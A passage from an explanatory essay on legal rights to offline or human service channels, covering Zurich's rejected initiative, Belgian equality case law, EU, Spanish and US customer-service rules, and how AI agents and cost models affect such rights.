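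Zurich voted the other way in November 2025, rejecting the Pirate Party's initiative with 74.61% against, as Swissinfo's *Voters prevent Zurich from imposing 30km/h limit on main roads* reports. A milder counter-proposal, which left out the offline right, also lost, with 55.63% against. The initiative combined six rights, including a right to be forgotten and a right not to be judged by a machine, according to Kantonsrat Zürich, the cantonal parliament. Someone who wanted to keep paper forms might have voted against it because of one of the other five, so the result is weak evidence of how popular the offline right was by itself.

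#### What Belgium's courts accept as an alternative

Belgium has no explicit right to stay offline, but its courts and legal advisers have derived part of such a right from the principle of equality. In *Human rights and digital divide*, Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck trace this to a dispute over the country's official journal, which publishes new laws. At the end of 2002, Parliament replaced the printed journal with a website and kept three paper copies. The Constitutional Court struck down the change in 2004 because many people would lose effective access to the law and the state had done too little to help them. Parliament then added a free telephone helpdesk, and the court accepted the new arrangement in 2007.

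The court therefore protected access to the laws without requiring a paper version. The ruling helps people who want to find out what a law says, but is less useful to those who prefer print.

The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, has since applied similar reasoning to school records, court hearings by video and a register of cats. In its most demanding opinion, on online public services in Brussels in August 2023, the Council said the law itself should specify the cost, quality, opening hours and proximity of the offline alternative. It also refused to assume that a telephone line could replace a counter, since some people don't have a telephone. Whether people can use an alternative depends on these details, but the opinion was only advisory.

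The law generally requires less of companies than of public bodies. But in another 2023 opinion, the Council accepted that Parliament could make banks provide cash machines and printed statements throughout the country, because banking serves a general interest. It is less clear what people can demand from companies without a specific law. Two Belgian organisations have taken the national railway to court over cheap fares available only in its app. When Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck wrote, no court had applied Belgium's anti-discrimination laws to this kind of problem.

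Belgian protection is for people who lack the equipment or skills to go online, particularly because of a disability, so a person who could use the website but prefers not to has a much weaker claim.

### A person, a decision or a transfer

Keeping a channel open doesn't guarantee that someone with authority will answer. In a 2024 FCA survey cited by HM Treasury, 26% of consumers found it difficult or impossible to reach the right person to resolve a query. Some newer laws and bills address this directly, but their requirements differ.

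| Law or bill | What the customer can get | Must a person make or review the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2023/2673 on financial services sold at a distance | a person to explain the product | no |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service | a person on request | no |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | a transfer to an employee in the United States | no |
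| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | human intervention in an automated decision | yes, for some decisions |

The EU directive has applied since 19 June 2026. If a company uses a chatbot or a similar online tool to explain a financial product, the customer can ask for a person before she signs. After signing, she can ask for one only "in justified cases". The seller bears the cost. Its employee has to help the customer understand the contract but doesn't have to change anything in it. EU rules written for a particular product can take precedence.

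Spain's law covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications. They may not rely only on automated answering, and they must connect most callers who want a person within three minutes. Without the time limit, a company could comply by putting callers in a two-hour queue. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to comply, so it's too early to judge the law's effect.

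The American bill would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to an employee in the United States if they ask. It is partly a jobs measure and would also penalise companies that move call centres abroad. The transfer would not itself give the employee any power to help the customer.

Only the data protection rule deals with the decision itself. It applies when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and it lets the person affected contest the result. A company can avoid the rule by giving an employee a real part in the original decision. Suppose an insurer's software cancels a woman's policy because her payment came two days late. In the EU, she could use this rule to have an employee reconsider the cancellation, while the three other measures might only put her in touch with an employee who can't reinstate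 the policy.

AI agents could make these rights more expensive for companies. If 10% of a company's 1,000 daily callers ask for a person, it needs staff for 100 conversations. If most callers used agents that always asked for a person, it might need staff for 900. The company could reasonably offer agents a separate route, as long as customers trying to avoid its app didn't have to use the app to prove they were human.

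### A right not to use the internet

Hardly any law orders people to go online, but someone who can claim a benefit or pay a tax only through a website has to use the internet in practice. Kloza, Kużelewska and colleagues (2025), in *The Right Not to Use the Internet*, call this a "de facto obligation" and see it as a problem for democracy, because it affects how people exercise their rights and fulfil their duties. Kloza, a legal scholar, had already argued for a right not to use the internet in a 2024 article. In practice, this right would oblige institutions to provide an alternative to their online services.

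The argument for requiring a human or offline channel is strongest for the state, since people can't choose another tax office and may face a penalty for failing to file. It is weaker for a shop with many competitors, and essential private services fall in between. According to EDRi, the German campaign group Digitalcourage began its petition for a constitutional right partly because of parcel lockers that open only with an app and discount rail tickets no longer sold from machines.

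Cost is the most obvious objection. Zurich's government warned that it would have to create expensive parallel structures. Suppose an office handles 100,000 applications a year, at £2 for each online application and £20 for each paper one. If everyone applied online, the total would be £200,000. If 5% used paper, it would be £290,000, which is 45% more but only an extra 90p per application when spread across all of them. The cost per paper application would rise as fewer people used paper, because the office would still need someone who knew how to process the forms.

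Fraud is a more serious objection for some channels than for others. The Swedish police warned that protecting cash had to be balanced against the risk of money laundering, and the limit on payment size partly addresses that concern. People can forge signatures on paper forms, so an office may need stricter identity checks offline. But fraud happens online too, so the risk doesn't justify having no offline route.

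An offline route could also slow down service for the majority, mainly when applicants compete for the same thing. Otherwise, an office can usually decide online applications without waiting for posted ones. But if a council allocates school places in one round, it has to wait for the post before it can tell anyone the result. Letting online applicants choose first would be quicker but would make the paper route nearly worthless.

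Some people also doubt that a new right would add anything. A Swiss member of parliament called the idea "more symbolic than useful", and Zurich's government said existing rights were enough. The Belgian cases partly support this view, since equality law has already produced some offline alternatives, though mainly for people who can't get online. Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck also warn that a right to alternatives could leave those people permanently in a separate, inferior system. They want it to come with a right to help in getting online.

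#### Someone who uses the internet but refuses an agent

Most of these protections would poorly serve a person who refuses to use AI agents. Suppose a woman is willing to fill in a form on a public website, but the office replaces the form with an interface for agents. A right to an offline life would let her use the counter, but it wouldn't restore the form, because the counter would already satisfy that right. She might have to take an afternoon off work for something she used to do at home in ten minutes.

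Schleswig-Holstein's article would help her a little more. It guarantees electronic access, but an agent interface is electronic too, so she would have to argue that the office had disadvantaged her for refusing to use one. In Belgium she would find it hard to claim to belong to a digitally vulnerable group, because she had filled in the old form without trouble.

Digitalcourage's proposal comes closest to protecting people who don't use AI agents. It would ban discrimination against people who choose not to use a particular device or digital platform. A court could well treat an AI agent as such a platform, and because the wording protects a choice, a person who refused to use an agent would not have to prove that she was unable to. The new EU rules on boarding passes are similarly strong because they specify what an airline can't demand, including an app and an account. A law could likewise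 bar essential services from requiring an AI agent.

Zurich's proposed right not to be judged by a machine would not have helped her, because it covered software that institutions use to make decisions, and she objects to having software act for her.

### Matching the rule to the cause

A legal duty on all providers to keep a human or offline channel works best where competition would otherwise make each of them close it. If every insurer has to keep a telephone line, no rival can undercut the others by doing without one. A duty also suits cash, because cash is more useful when more businesses accept it. But a provider can comply while offering a very poor service, so the law has to set standards for opening hours, waiting times and what staff can do.

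A shared facility is usually cheaper when fixed costs are high and users are few. Suppose ten insurers, each with 10,000 customers, replace their separate lines with a shared one that costs £100,000 a year to run, so each pays £10,000. If half of the line's users would leave an insurer that withdrew from it, the closing threshold falls from 33% of customers to about 3%. But if only a fifth would leave, an insurer would gain by withdrawing however cheap the shared line was. The law may therefore also need to require firms to take part, which is roughly what Britain now plans for in-person banking.

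A subsidy makes more sense where a channel serves so few people that even a shared one would lose money, as on a small island. Taxpayers bear the cost instead of a few local businesses. The subsidy has to pay for the channel itself. Economists have simulated subsidising older savers at American banks to take up mobile banking, but this would make the loss of a branch easier to bear without keeping it open. A modest subsidy also won't keep a channel open if the company is closing it for some other reason, such as wanting customers in its own app.

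A ban on surcharges can backfire on its own, because an insurer that can't charge telephone users a few pounds extra may close the line instead, as in the earlier cost model. A ban is much more useful alongside a duty to keep the line open, because the insurer could otherwise meet that duty and charge £200 for a renewal by telephone. The ban would also need to cover discounts for customers who use AI agents, since these have the same effect as a surcharge.

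All four measures could fail if institutions redesign their procedures to suit agents. An insurer might keep a well-staffed, free telephone line and still give customers only an hour to accept each quote. To prevent that, a law would have to regulate the procedure itself, for example by requiring insurers to hold every quote open for two weeks. Customers with agents could still accept at once, although insurers might raise prices slightly to cover the risk of holding offers open that long.
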